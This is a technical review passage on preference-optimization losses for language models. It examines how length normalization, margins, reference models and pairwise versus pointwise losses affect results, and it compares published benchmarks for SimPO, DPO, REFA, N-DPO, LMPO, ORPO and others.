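The evidence that margins carry information about quality is stronger when people or judges rate the strength of each preference. Khorasani and colleagues checked whether these ratings predict agreement among raters. They set aside one rater's verdict and kept only cases where the others agreed on the better answer. The rater they had set aside agreed with the others 96.4 percent of the time when the others' preference was weak and 100 percent when it was strong. The ratings therefore contain information, but we can't tell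 from them whether a strong preference reflects a larger difference in quality or less noise.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, obtain margins from a simpler question: which of two preferences is stronger? Their loss requires the stronger pair to lead by at least as much as the weaker pair currently does. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback with six random seeds and compared two ways of choosing which preferences to compare:

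- Using every pair equally often gave the best accuracy at ranking held-out answers, about 8 points above the nearest baseline.
- Choosing pairs at random made strong preferences appear more often in training, and this version generated the best answers.

Both versions use the same kind of margin, so the better answers came at least partly from training more often on pairs with clear preferences. But the second version also beat a loss that multiplies each pair's term by its score gap, so the margin itself may help too.

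Tuning is harder to rule out as an explanation, because α-DPO and γ-PO each add another setting to SimPO's two. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that β multiplies the gradient in both SimPO and α-DPO, so retuning it can also change the size of the training steps, although AdamW cancels much of this effect. γ-SimPO's Arena-Hard gains may also partly reflect a weak SimPO run. On Llama 3, adding ordinary label smoothing to SimPO raised its Arena-Hard score by 5.0 points, almost as much as γ-PO did, but lowered both AlpacaEval win rates.

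Variation between training runs also makes small leads hard to interpret. Khorasani and colleagues tested γ-PO on DPO with γ₀ = 0.02 and τ = 10, and subtracted only the difference between γ_i and γ₀. By the formula above, that difference is at most about 0.00004, so this was effectively plain DPO. Even so, the 1B model won 54.6 percent of comparisons with the DPO baseline on 800 prompts (interval 51.3 to 57.9) and 47.3 percent on another 400. The intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs. A lead of 4 or 5 points from a single run in this setup, such as the strength margin's 54.8 percent, may therefore be chance. The full method's 65.3 percent is much harder to explain by chance.

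Randomly shuffling the same margins among the pairs would test more directly whether the gains come from quality information. If the gains remained, they could not come from knowing which answers are much better.

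## Side effects of dividing by length

Length normalization may replace one way of exploiting length with another. In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can satisfy a length-normalized loss by shortening poor answers instead of learning what is wrong with them. They call this the URSLA shortcut, after their "Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion" conjecture.

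### The truncation shortcut

Their argument has three steps:

1. For at least some coherent answers, average log-likelihood per token rises with length, because text gets easier to predict once its direction is clear. This is the conjecture.
2. A length-normalized loss falls when the average log-likelihood of a rejected answer falls.
3. Shortening a rejected answer therefore lowers the loss, whatever the answer says.

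Suppose a rejected answer has 100 tokens. The first 50 have an average log-probability of −1.4 nats and the last 50 average −1.0, so the whole answer averages −1.2. Removing the last 50 tokens lowers the average to −1.4. With β at 2, that adds 0.4 to the preferred answer's lead, although the model has learned nothing about quality.

The conjecture has reasonable support. In Gupta and colleagues' plots for UltraFeedback answers, uncertainty per token fell with length for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Meng and colleagues also found that average log-likelihood rises with length on held-out answers.

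The third step is much weaker. Gupta and colleagues derive it with the chain rule, multiplying the effect of uncertainty on the loss by the effect of length on uncertainty. But a rejected answer is fixed text, so changing the model's parameters can't change the answer's length. The gradient instead lowers the probability of the tokens in that answer, including its end marker. This makes the model less likely to stop there, which is the opposite of truncation. Dividing by length strengthens the effect for short rejected answers, because each of their tokens gets a larger coefficient. Sampling new answers between rounds of training doesn't fix the derivation, since the gradient does not pass through the sampling. A model could still learn to stop early for other reasons, such as short preferred answers in the data.

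### A penalty on stopping early

REFA's remedy is a penalty on the probability of the end marker:

λ · Σ P_θ(end marker at position |y|) · max(0, T − |y|).

The sum runs over all answers to a prompt, and T is the length of the longest one. With λ at 5 × 10⁻⁵, an answer 200 tokens shorter than the longest increases the loss by 0.01 times its probability of stopping. The penalty applies to both good and poor answers, so it encourages longer answers in general.

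The rest of the loss compares a set of good answers with a set of poor ones. Writing s(y) for β times the average log-likelihood, it is

−log [ Σ_good e^(s(y)) / (Σ_good e^(s(y)) + κ · Σ_poor e^(s(y))) ],

where κ sets the weight of the poor answers. With one answer in each set, this reduces to −log σ(s_w − s_l − log κ), which is SimPO's loss with a margin of log κ. Gupta and colleagues use values of κ from 2 to 4, equivalent to margins of 0.69 to 1.39. REFA is therefore close to SimPO with several answers per prompt and a penalty on stopping.

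In an ablation on Mistral-Base, answers grew longer as λ rose, and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ gave the best balance of scores. Gupta and colleagues also tested a term with the opposite effect on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which encourages the model to stop where the training answers stop. Answers got shorter, and the length-controlled (LC) win rate again improved up to a moderate strength. Since mildly encouraging either longer or shorter answers helped, the first result is not good evidence that models had been stopping too early. A third version steers answers towards a budget of 128 to 512 tokens. Average length approached the budget as the term grew stronger, but enforcing the budget strictly lowered the win rate.

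REFA's best result is a raw win rate of 60.29 percent and an LC win rate of 52.17 percent on AlpacaEval 2, with Llama 3 8B Instruct. It comes after three rounds of training on newly sampled answers. The only other method in that comparison is SPPO, which also trains in rounds and reached 39.85 and 38.78 percent. After a single round, REFA and SimPO compare as follows, in percent:

| Setup | REFA: LC | REFA: raw | REFA: Arena-Hard | SimPO: LC | SimPO: raw | SimPO: Arena-Hard |
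|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 22.8 | 20.4 | 15.7 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 |
| Llama-3-Base | 25.6 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 22.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 32.5 | 34.6 | 25.9 | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 49.7 | 50.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 |

REFA's large lead over SimPO in Llama-3-Instruct is weak evidence about the penalty's effect, because the two methods used different reward models. Gupta and colleagues used an 8B reward model from Skywork for REFA but copied SimPO's scores from its paper, where the small ranking model PairRM had chosen the pairs. When Meng and colleagues switched to ArmoRM, SimPO's LC win rate reached 53.7 percent, higher than REFA's after three rounds. The Base setups are a fairer comparison because both methods used UltraFeedback's existing answers. In those setups, REFA was about level with SimPO on Mistral and 2.0 to 3.6 points ahead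 on Llama.

Truncation remains a prediction, because Gupta and colleagues do not count truncated answers. They describe SimPO's answers as terse compared with REFA's, but both of the SimPO answers they print are complete. REFA's version of one of them, a dinner invitation, continues past its signature with a second sign-off and notes to the user. SimPO's answers were also longer than DPO's in three of SimPO's four original setups, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to stop early.

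### Falling likelihoods and N-DPO

A better-documented fault is that DPO and SimPO both allow the likelihood of preferred answers to fall. Dividing by length does not prevent this.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, propose a remedy called N-DPO. It divides DPO's log-ratios by length and adds a penalty:

λ · ( log { [p_θ(y_w) + p_θ(y_l)] / [p_ref(y_w) + p_ref(y_l)] } )².

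Here p is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. Suppose both answers average −1.0 nats per token under the reference model, so each has a p of 0.37. If training lowers the rejected answer's average to −2.0, its p falls to 0.14. The penalty is then zero only if the preferred answer's average rises to −0.51. N-SimPO adds the same penalty to SimPO, and so brings back the reference model that SimPO dropped.

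Im and colleagues justify the penalty as a way to keep the total probability of the two answers constant, so that unrated answers do not become more likely. With geometric means, the penalty in practice anchors likelihood per token, not total probability. A 200-token answer with an average log-probability of −1.0 nats per token has a probability of e^(−200), so two such answers hold almost none of the model's probability before or after training.

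Three models were trained on UltraFeedback and then given seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. In one of these, HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage. The table shows how scores changed from the starting model, in percentage points.

| Model | Test | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | HellaSwag | −1.45 | −0.95 | −7.47 | −6.87 |
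| Mistral 7B Instruct | average of seven | −2.80 | −0.98 | −3.27 | −3.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | HellaSwag | +6.43 | +6.24 | −5.49 | −0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | average of seven | −3.25 | +3.04 | +1.14 | +3.69 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | HellaSwag | +0.27 | +3.52 | −1.17 | −3.49 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | average of seven | −1.58 | +0.72 | −0.73 | −4.81 |

On Mistral, SimPO lost 7.47 points on HellaSwag and N-DPO lost 0.95, though their length-controlled win rates were close, at 26.3 and 25.5 percent. N-DPO's penalty explains little of the HellaSwag gap, since plain DPO lost 1.45 points without it and adding it to SimPO recovered only 0.6.

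SimPO's margin is a more likely cause. Im and colleagues chose γ = 1.6 and β = 3 for Mistral, and their formula subtracts βγ, which makes the target gap 1.6 nats per token. Even if their code subtracts only γ, the gap is 0.53, more than four times the 0.12 that Meng and colleagues chose for the same model. N-SimPO used an even larger γ of 2.0. The fall in HellaSwag may not mean lost knowledge, because the test software compares the likelihoods of the possible endings, which a large margin can distort.

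N-DPO beat DPO on the seven-test average for every model, but it makes two changes to DPO. To separate their effects, Im and colleagues set λ to zero, which leaves plain LN-DPO. They report this comparison only for AlpacaEval 2, so it is unclear which change protected scores on the other tests. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent.

| Model | LN-DPO: raw | N-DPO: raw | LN-DPO: LC | N-DPO: LC |
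|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 16.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 30.6 | 31.8 | 28.5 | 29.4 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 8.8 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 |

The penalty helped in all six comparisons, but by less than 2 points. N-DPO's scores also differ between this ablation and the main results, where the Llama model scored about 4 points lower, at 27.6 percent raw and 25.0 percent LC. Im and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is larger than any effect in the ablation.

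The penalty seems to keep likelihoods from falling on some models but not others. On Llama, the likelihood of preferred answers stayed similar throughout N-DPO training. In a sample of tokens scored with Mistral, the average log-ratio to the reference model was −0.30 nats after DPO and −0.48 after N-DPO, and with OLMo it was −0.16 and −0.38. The larger drops after N-DPO are probably due to its more aggressive training settings. Its learning rate was about three times DPO's, and on Mistral its β of 1.0 is equivalent to roughly 0.004 for summed log-ratios, compared with 0.03 for DPO.

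On Mistral, about 5 percent of tokens account for two thirds of the net decline in the likelihood of preferred answers after DPO. Im and colleagues suggest this concentration is why the text a model writes can improve even as that likelihood drops.

On Mistral, adding a supervised term to DPO protected test scores better than N-DPO did. The seven-test average rose by 3.9 points, but the length-controlled (LC) win rate was only 20.1 percent.

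### LMPO's margin

*Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* proposes another remedy, LMPO, which builds the protection into the margin. Writing ℓ(y) for average log-likelihood per token, its loss is

−log σ( β[ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l)] − λ·m* − log h ),

where h is a constant home advantage and m* is a standardized version of

m = (1 − p_w) · (1 − (p_w − p_l)⁵).

Each p lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the answer's average log-likelihood. The fifth power makes the second factor almost irrelevant, since that factor is still 0.97 when p_w exceeds p_l by 0.5. The margin is therefore roughly 1 − p_w, and because the model can shrink it by making the preferred answer more likely, the margin works much like a supervised term.

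To control length, LMPO multiplies each answer's ℓ by the mean length of the two answers divided by that answer's own length, then converts the result to p. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens, the other has 300, and both average −1.0 nats. Then m is 0.87 if the shorter answer is preferred and 0.48 if the longer one is. Pairs in which the shorter answer is preferred therefore get a larger margin, which gives them more weight.

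*Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* reports that, in Llama-3-Base, the likelihoods of both answers fell less with LMPO than with SimPO, while the gap between them was similar. The next table shows how LMPO differs from SimPO in score (in percentage points) and in the length of its AlpacaEval answers.

| Setup | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | Answer length |
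|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | +3.2 | −1.6 | −0.5 | −25% |
| Mistral-Instruct | +0.1 | −3.7 | +1.2 | −20% |
| Llama-3-Base | −0.3 | −2.3 | +3.2 | −12% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0% |

LMPO's answers were shorter in three setups but had lower raw win rates. LMPO's gain in length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Base also depends on a weak SimPO run, which scored 17.7 percent, compared with the 21.5 percent Meng and colleagues had reported.

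A test of λ raises more doubt about the remedy. In Mistral-Base, increasing λ from 0.05 to 1.0 raised the LC win rate from 16.1 to 20.9 percent and cut answer length by 23 percent, but the raw win rate rose only from 14.6 to 14.9 percent. The likelihood of preferred answers also fell faster at the higher λ, although the margin was supposed to prevent that decline. A developer who chose λ by LC win rate would therefore pick the setting that protects likelihood least.

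Removing the length factor unexpectedly shortened Llama-3-Base's Arena-Hard answers from 1,114 to 843 tokens, though a tokenizer fault that sometimes adds a second start marker may have distorted those lengths. The paper acknowledges that LMPO does poorly on GSM8K.

### Training without a reference model

SimPO has nothing in its loss that pulls the model back towards its starting point. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, connect it to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the model's answers are:

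E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π).

The best policy is proportional to exp(r(x, y)/α). Solving for the reward and putting it into the Bradley-Terry model, as in DPO's derivation, gives

−log σ( α log π_θ(y_w|x) − α log π_θ(y_l|x) ).

This is SimPO without length normalization or a margin, the same version that produced long, repetitive text in Meng and colleagues' ablation. Çağatan and Akgün say they add both components afterwards for practical reasons. The theory explains how a loss without a reference model can arise, but it does not justify dividing by length. If anything, it shows why some correction is necessary, because −log π grows with every token, so an entropy bonus rewards longer answers.

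A later experiment tested the entropy bonus online, where the model keeps writing new answers and a separate reward model scores them. Pythia models learned to summarize Reddit posts, with the bonus divided by length, and GPT-4o mini compared their summaries with human-written ones. The main problem was overoptimization, in which the reward model's scores rise while the summaries get worse.

| Model | With a KL penalty | With an entropy bonus |
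|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ | failed at 10⁻⁶, stable at 10⁻⁷ |
| Pythia 2.8B | stable at 10⁻⁶ | failed at 10⁻⁷ and at 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Pythia 6.9B | stable at 10⁻⁶ | failed at 10⁻⁶, stable at 10⁻⁷ |

The entropy bonus does not explain why some runs were stable, since the 1B model did about as well with the bonus set to zero. Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to the bonus rewarding further drift, because it grows as the model's own answers become less likely. A KL penalty instead grows as the model moves away from the reference and pulls it back. Limiting the size of each update did not prevent the 2.8B model from failing. Reversing the sign of the bonus stabilized the 1B model at 10⁻⁶, but no setting worked at 2.8B. Each configuration ran only once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst may be chance.

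Çağatan and Akgün ran a smaller offline experiment that tests SimPO, which the online runs do not, since SimPO learns from fixed pairs. They trained Pythia 1B on the same summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, SimPO overoptimized at every margin, including zero. Larger margins made the overoptimization worse, and the likelihood of the answers collapsed. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO worked well and a suitable margin helped.

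This agrees with the reply from SimPO's developers, Meng and colleagues, who report that SimPO stays close to its starting model when the learning rate is small, even without explicit regularization. Ahrabian and colleagues' search on Phi-3 Medium supports them, since the best SimPO model drifted less than the best DPO model. But a small learning rate offers only limited protection, because SimPO's Llama 3 model became much worse at mathematics when the rate was higher.

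Çağatan and Akgün suggest that a reference model may contribute little beyond a bounded margin in offline training. They base this on the finding that the reference model's average preference within each batch stayed in a narrow range. But an average can hide large differences between individual pairs, such as those Yang and colleagues found in SimPO's Llama data.

### When shorter answers become overconfident

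Suppressing length may lead a model to exploit another feature that the reward model scores highly. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. An 8B reward model from Skywork scored the answers, and a length penalty subtracted λ points of reward per 100 tokens. Each value of λ had four runs with different random seeds.

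| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. With the length penalty, answers became 17 percent shorter, but the model got far more open-ended trivia questions (TriviaQA) wrong and became more confident. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which suggests that the penalty caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning in general. One plausible mechanism is that penalizing length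 discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers as confident.

Unlike some other features, the rate at which the model gave in to users' objections did not change significantly. Length and flattery are related in other data, however. Across 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not.

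A second experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* used reward models, corrected for length after training, to choose the best of several answers. On AlpacaEval, one correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. The correction looked successful only because the check pooled answers to different prompts.

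Neither experiment used a length-normalized preference loss. The token penalty is closer to R-DPO, which caused a similar shift towards Markdown formatting on MultiPref. SimPO and LN-DPO do not directly penalize length, so they may cause less of this shift, or none. The length-controlled win rate cannot show whether this is so because it adjusts only for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published bias corrections, none of which measured how confident the trained model's own answers had become.

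## Large comparisons under a shared training setup

The developers of the winning loss reported most of the gains described so far, and they often tuned their own loss more widely than its rivals or copied the rivals' scores from another paper. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues trained and tuned eight losses themselves and found that SimPO's lead over DPO mostly disappeared.

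The study fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraChat, then ran preference training on UltraFeedback. It also trained the 3B model on the TL;DR summaries. For most losses, it tried at least six values of β with three or four learning rates. For the 8B model, the best β ranged from 0.0003 to 1.0 depending on the loss, so using the same β for every loss would have put some at a severe disadvantage.

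In the table, the TL;DR column gives the percentage of 500 summaries that GPT-4o preferred to the dataset's own. The length-controlled (LC) win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, and the Arena-Hard column includes 95 percent intervals.

| Loss | Normalized by length | TL;DR | 3B: LC | 8B: LC | 8B: Arena-Hard | 8B: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 (17.1–20.8) | 5.31 |
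| IPO | no | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 (17.5–20.6) | 5.22 |
| SimPO | yes | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 (19.6–23.4) | 5.31 |
| ORPO | yes | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 (18.9–22.9) | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | no | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 (15.5–19.1) | 5.16 |
| NCA | no | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 (13.6–16.7) | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | no | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 (13.7–16.8) | 5.14 |
| ASFT | yes | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 (11.9–15.0) | 4.96 |

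On TL;DR, seven of the eight losses scored between 90 and 93 percent, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. TL;DR is a weak test of length normalization because most of its summaries are short and similar in length, so tuning β can largely replace normalization.

### SimPO's lead over a tuned DPO

The 8B setup closely resembles the Llama-3-Base setup in the SimPO paper, where SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points on LC win rate and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Here SimPO led by less than 1 point on LC win rate and 2.5 on Arena-Hard, and the Arena-Hard intervals overlap.

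The contrast is sharper on Mistral 7B, where both teams used the same base model and datasets. Meng and colleagues reported LC win rates of 21.5 percent for SimPO and 15.1 for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues reported 23.1 percent for SimPO, and their DPO model scored higher than Cal-DPO, which got 22.5. SimPO's lead shrank from 6.4 points to less than 0.6, mainly because DPO improved by more than 7 points. Each team ran its own supervised stage, which may explain part of this improvement, but better tuning of DPO probably matters too.

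DPO worked best with a β of 0.003 on Llama 8B and 0.005 on Mistral. *Tulu 3* and Ahrabian et al. tested only larger values for DPO, which may have made it look worse than it is. For 250-token answers, a β of 0.003 is equivalent to 0.75 in a length-normalized loss, close to the 1.0 that worked best for SimPO on Llama 8B.

At 8B, DPO had the larger hyperparameter search, with 18 combinations of β and learning rate. SimPO was tried with seven values of β, a single learning rate and a target gap fixed at 0.5 nats per token. A fuller search might have raised SimPO's score a little. On Mistral, however, SimPO had the larger search, with eight values of β and seven margins, and its LC lead was still under 0.6 points.

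Gorbatovski and colleagues kept each loss's original treatment of length and did not include LN-DPO among their eight losses, so they never varied normalization by itself. The closest test is to compare SimPO and ORPO, which normalize by length, with DPO and IPO, though SimPO and ORPO also lack a reference model. At 8B, the two normalized losses averaged 0.5 points higher on LC win rate and about 2 points higher on Arena-Hard. At 3B, they averaged 0.7 points lower on LC win rate. These results show no sign of a large, general benefit from normalization.

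IPO makes a useful comparison for SimPO because this version sums its log-ratios, unlike the common implementation that averages them.

| Model | LC: IPO | LC: SimPO | Raw: IPO | Raw: SimPO | Arena-Hard: IPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 11.9 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 27.7 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 19.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 23.1 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 15.9 | 22.3 |

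SimPO had a higher raw win rate than IPO but a lower LC win rate on all three models. If length normalization mainly helped by suiting AlpacaEval's length adjustment, one would expect the reverse. Most of these differences are small, but SimPO's Arena-Hard lead of 6.4 points on Mistral is well outside the intervals. SimPO's answers may have been longer than IPO's, but the results do not include answer lengths, so they cannot show whether any of these losses reduces verbosity.

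### Why ORPO caught up

ORPO did about as well as SimPO here, but had trailed it by 25 points in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Gorbatovski and colleagues made two changes to ORPO.

They first removed ORPO's supervised term and ran a separate supervised stage before preference training. Using only UltraFeedback, this version reached an LC win rate of 24.1 percent, compared with 14.8 for the original one-stage ORPO and 23.4 for DPO. Running the separate stage but keeping the supervised term during preference training gave 13.4 percent.

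Adding and tuning a β then raised the LC win rate by another 3.5 points on Llama 8B, and the TL;DR win rate by 7 points. The gains from both changes support the explanation that ORPO's formula was sound but its supervised term and fixed scale limited its performance. The large gap between two similar length-normalized losses therefore came mostly from how people trained them.

Losses that use a reference model were less likely to deteriorate when the ratio of learning rate to β was poorly chosen, although their best scores were no higher than those of losses without one. DPO and IPO also did better than SimPO and ORPO when the supervised stage used only 1 to 5 percent of UltraChat. With 10 percent of the data, all the losses reached at least 95 percent of their full-data scores.

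### Comparing answers or scoring each one separately

The largest difference at 8B was between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, r_w − r_l. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO all work this way. A pointwise loss has separate terms for the two answers, one that raises r_w and one that lowers r_l. ASFT, for example, uses

−log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l),

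where r is β times the log-odds that ORPO uses.

Suppose the preferred answer has a reward of 3 and the rejected answer a reward of 1. A pairwise logistic loss gives the pair a weight of 0.12, because the preferred answer already leads by 2. ASFT pushes the preferred answer up only slightly (0.05) but pushes the rejected answer down strongly (0.73), because the rejected answer's reward is still positive. If both rewards fall by 2, the pairwise weight stays the same, but both of ASFT's pushes become 0.27.

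DPO's loss does not change when the rewards of both answers to a prompt shift by the same amount, and its derivation relies on this to cancel the partition function. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on correcting the overall reward level for each prompt, which does not affect which answer is better.

At 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The average gap was 5.1 points on LC win rate and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. If the grouping were arbitrary, the probability of a perfect separation would be 0.014, since eight losses can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. The same separation appeared on Mistral. At 3B, the gap in LC win rate was only 0.5 points (p = 0.057), and pairwise losses had no advantage on TL;DR.

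Length normalization does not explain the gap. DPO, IPO, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all lack it, yet DPO and IPO beat the other three. ASFT, which does normalize, came last.

Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that the gap varies because it appears only at intermediate difficulty. They suggest that a small model on a hard task cannot correct the reward levels anyway, while a model on an easy task has more capacity than it needs. They tested this with tiny neural networks that ranked pairs of numbers, adding a constant to both scores for half of the prompts. All the losses performed equally well until the constant was added, when pairwise losses did better in a network with three hidden units. The gap closed in networks with more than four.

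The toy experiment shows that the mechanism can work. It is weaker evidence about language models because there is no measure of difficulty independent of the results, so any setup without a gap can be classed as too easy or too hard.

### Mathematics with known answers

Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B on preference pairs of worked mathematics solutions. They tested the models on six sets of problems with known answers, so the scores did not depend on a judge model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

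| Loss | 7B: average of six | 14B: average of six | 7B: GSM8K | 14B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 22.2 | 24.0 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| DPO | 30.2 | 32.8 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| IPO | 30.0 | 32.3 | 82.4 | 86.6 |
| SimPO | 28.9 | 31.5 | 78.9 | 85.9 |
| ORPO | 29.7 | 32.8 | 83.0 | 86.9 |

SimPO improved greatly on the starting model but came last of the four at both sizes, 1.3 points behind DPO on average. Length normalization is probably not the cause, since ORPO also normalizes by length and matched DPO at 14B.

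The search for SimPO's settings covered 11 values of β and at least six target gaps. The best β at both model sizes was 20, the largest value tried, so a larger one might have done better. The best target gap was 0.8 nats per token at 7B and 0.05 at 14B. Because this sixteenfold difference arose between two sizes of the same model trained on the same data, the results give developers little guidance on choosing a margin.

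Another test kept the reward fixed and changed only the form of the loss. It used the reward from AlphaPO, another loss without a reference model:

r = (β/α) · (1 − e^(−α·ℓ)), where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per token.

As α approaches zero, this becomes βℓ, which is SimPO's reward. The pairwise version scored 29.5 percent at 7B and 31.6 percent at 14B, while the pointwise version scored 29.2 percent at both sizes. Both versions normalize by length in the same way, so the advantage of comparing answers directly at 14B did not come from a difference in length normalization.

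### Twenty variants of DPO

Li (2026) judged SimPO much more harshly in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* Li built OXRL, a framework that runs 51 training methods with the same code, and used it to compare DPO with 19 variants. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with each method, using five random seeds per method and preference pairs that the model had generated for GSM8K's training problems.

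No variant was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8 percent on GSM8K. Only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2 percent, or 11.5 points below DPO.

Two names in this comparison are misleading. "ODPO" means online DPO, not the DPO with an offset that Amini and colleagues propose. "RDPO" refers to a robust divergence penalty, whereas Park and colleagues' R-DPO penalizes length. The 20 methods also don't include LN-DPO, so the study has no version of DPO that changes only how length is treated.

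The lack of significant winners is only limited evidence that no variant beats DPO. Li made 19 comparisons and required a p-value below 0.0026 to limit false positives. DPO's score varied so much between runs that a variant with similar variation needed a lead of about 6 points to be significant. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not significant. Li states that five seeds gave an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point difference, which is hard to reconcile with ORPO's result.

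Li also concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 point. But even without SimPO, the averages in the study range from 41.7 to 53.9 percent. Some of that range is noise, and some may reflect settings that favor certain losses.

Because of a fault in the code, changing the seed did not change the order of the training data, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs. Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods with three seeds each. DPO then averaged 49.1 percent and SimPO 38.7 percent, so SimPO's deficit is real for the settings Li used.

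### The settings behind SimPO's deficit

Those settings were β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which imply a target gap of 5 nats per token. Meng and colleagues used gaps between 0.12 and 0.80. A gap of 5 nats requires the typical token in the preferred answer to be 148 times as likely as the typical token in the rejected one. If the preferred answer's tokens have a typical probability of 70 percent, the rejected answer's would have to fall to about 0.5 percent.

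The low β also prevents the loss from distinguishing between pairs. The next table shows a pair's weight in the gradient for different leads in average log-likelihood, under Li's settings and those Meng and colleagues chose for Llama-3-Base.

| Preferred answer's lead (nats per token) | Weight in OXRL (β = 0.1, γ = 0.5) | Weight in Llama-3-Base (β = 2, γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
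| 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

With Li's settings, almost every pair keeps a weight near 0.6, however well or badly the model ranks it. Training therefore keeps pushing the two responses in each pair apart, and no reference model limits this. Rafailov and colleagues had already warned that DPO can make a model degenerate when every pair gets the same weight.

The loss can hardly fall either. Raising the preferred answer's lead from 0 to 1 nat per token lowers the loss only from 0.97 to 0.91. This fits Li's plot for a 0.5B model, in which SimPO's validation loss stays flat.

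Li used a β of 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, but DPO multiplies β by a sum over tokens. For a 150-token solution, that is equivalent to a β of 15 in a length-normalized loss, 150 times SimPO's value, so the strength of regularization differed between the two losses.

Li reports using each variant's published default settings, but this is wrong for SimPO, whose developers recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5. Li also says that tuning would be unlikely to change the conclusion, whereas the mathematics experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that tuning matters a great deal. They used larger models from the same Qwen 2.5 family, and their best β for SimPO was 200 times Li's. After tuning, SimPO scored 4.0 points below DPO on GSM8K at 7B and 1.5 below at 14B.

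Li's result shows that SimPO can fail badly when a developer reuses a β meant for summed log-likelihoods. It cannot show that length normalization or a normal-sized margin harms training. AlphaPO ranked second to last in the same comparison, and its reward is close to SimPO's, so a similar problem may have affected it. ORPO, which averages log-likelihoods in its original form, ranked first.

### The reversal at 7B

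The ranking changed completely when Li trained the 7B model. SimPO came first, with 85.8 percent on GSM8K compared with 83.9 percent for DPO. Li used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, and concluded that the model's size caused the reversal.

SimPO's lead depends on how the test reads the answers. The main score counts a solution only if it gives the final answer in a required format. Li also reports a flexible score, which accepts answers in other formats:

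| 7B model | Required format (%) | Flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

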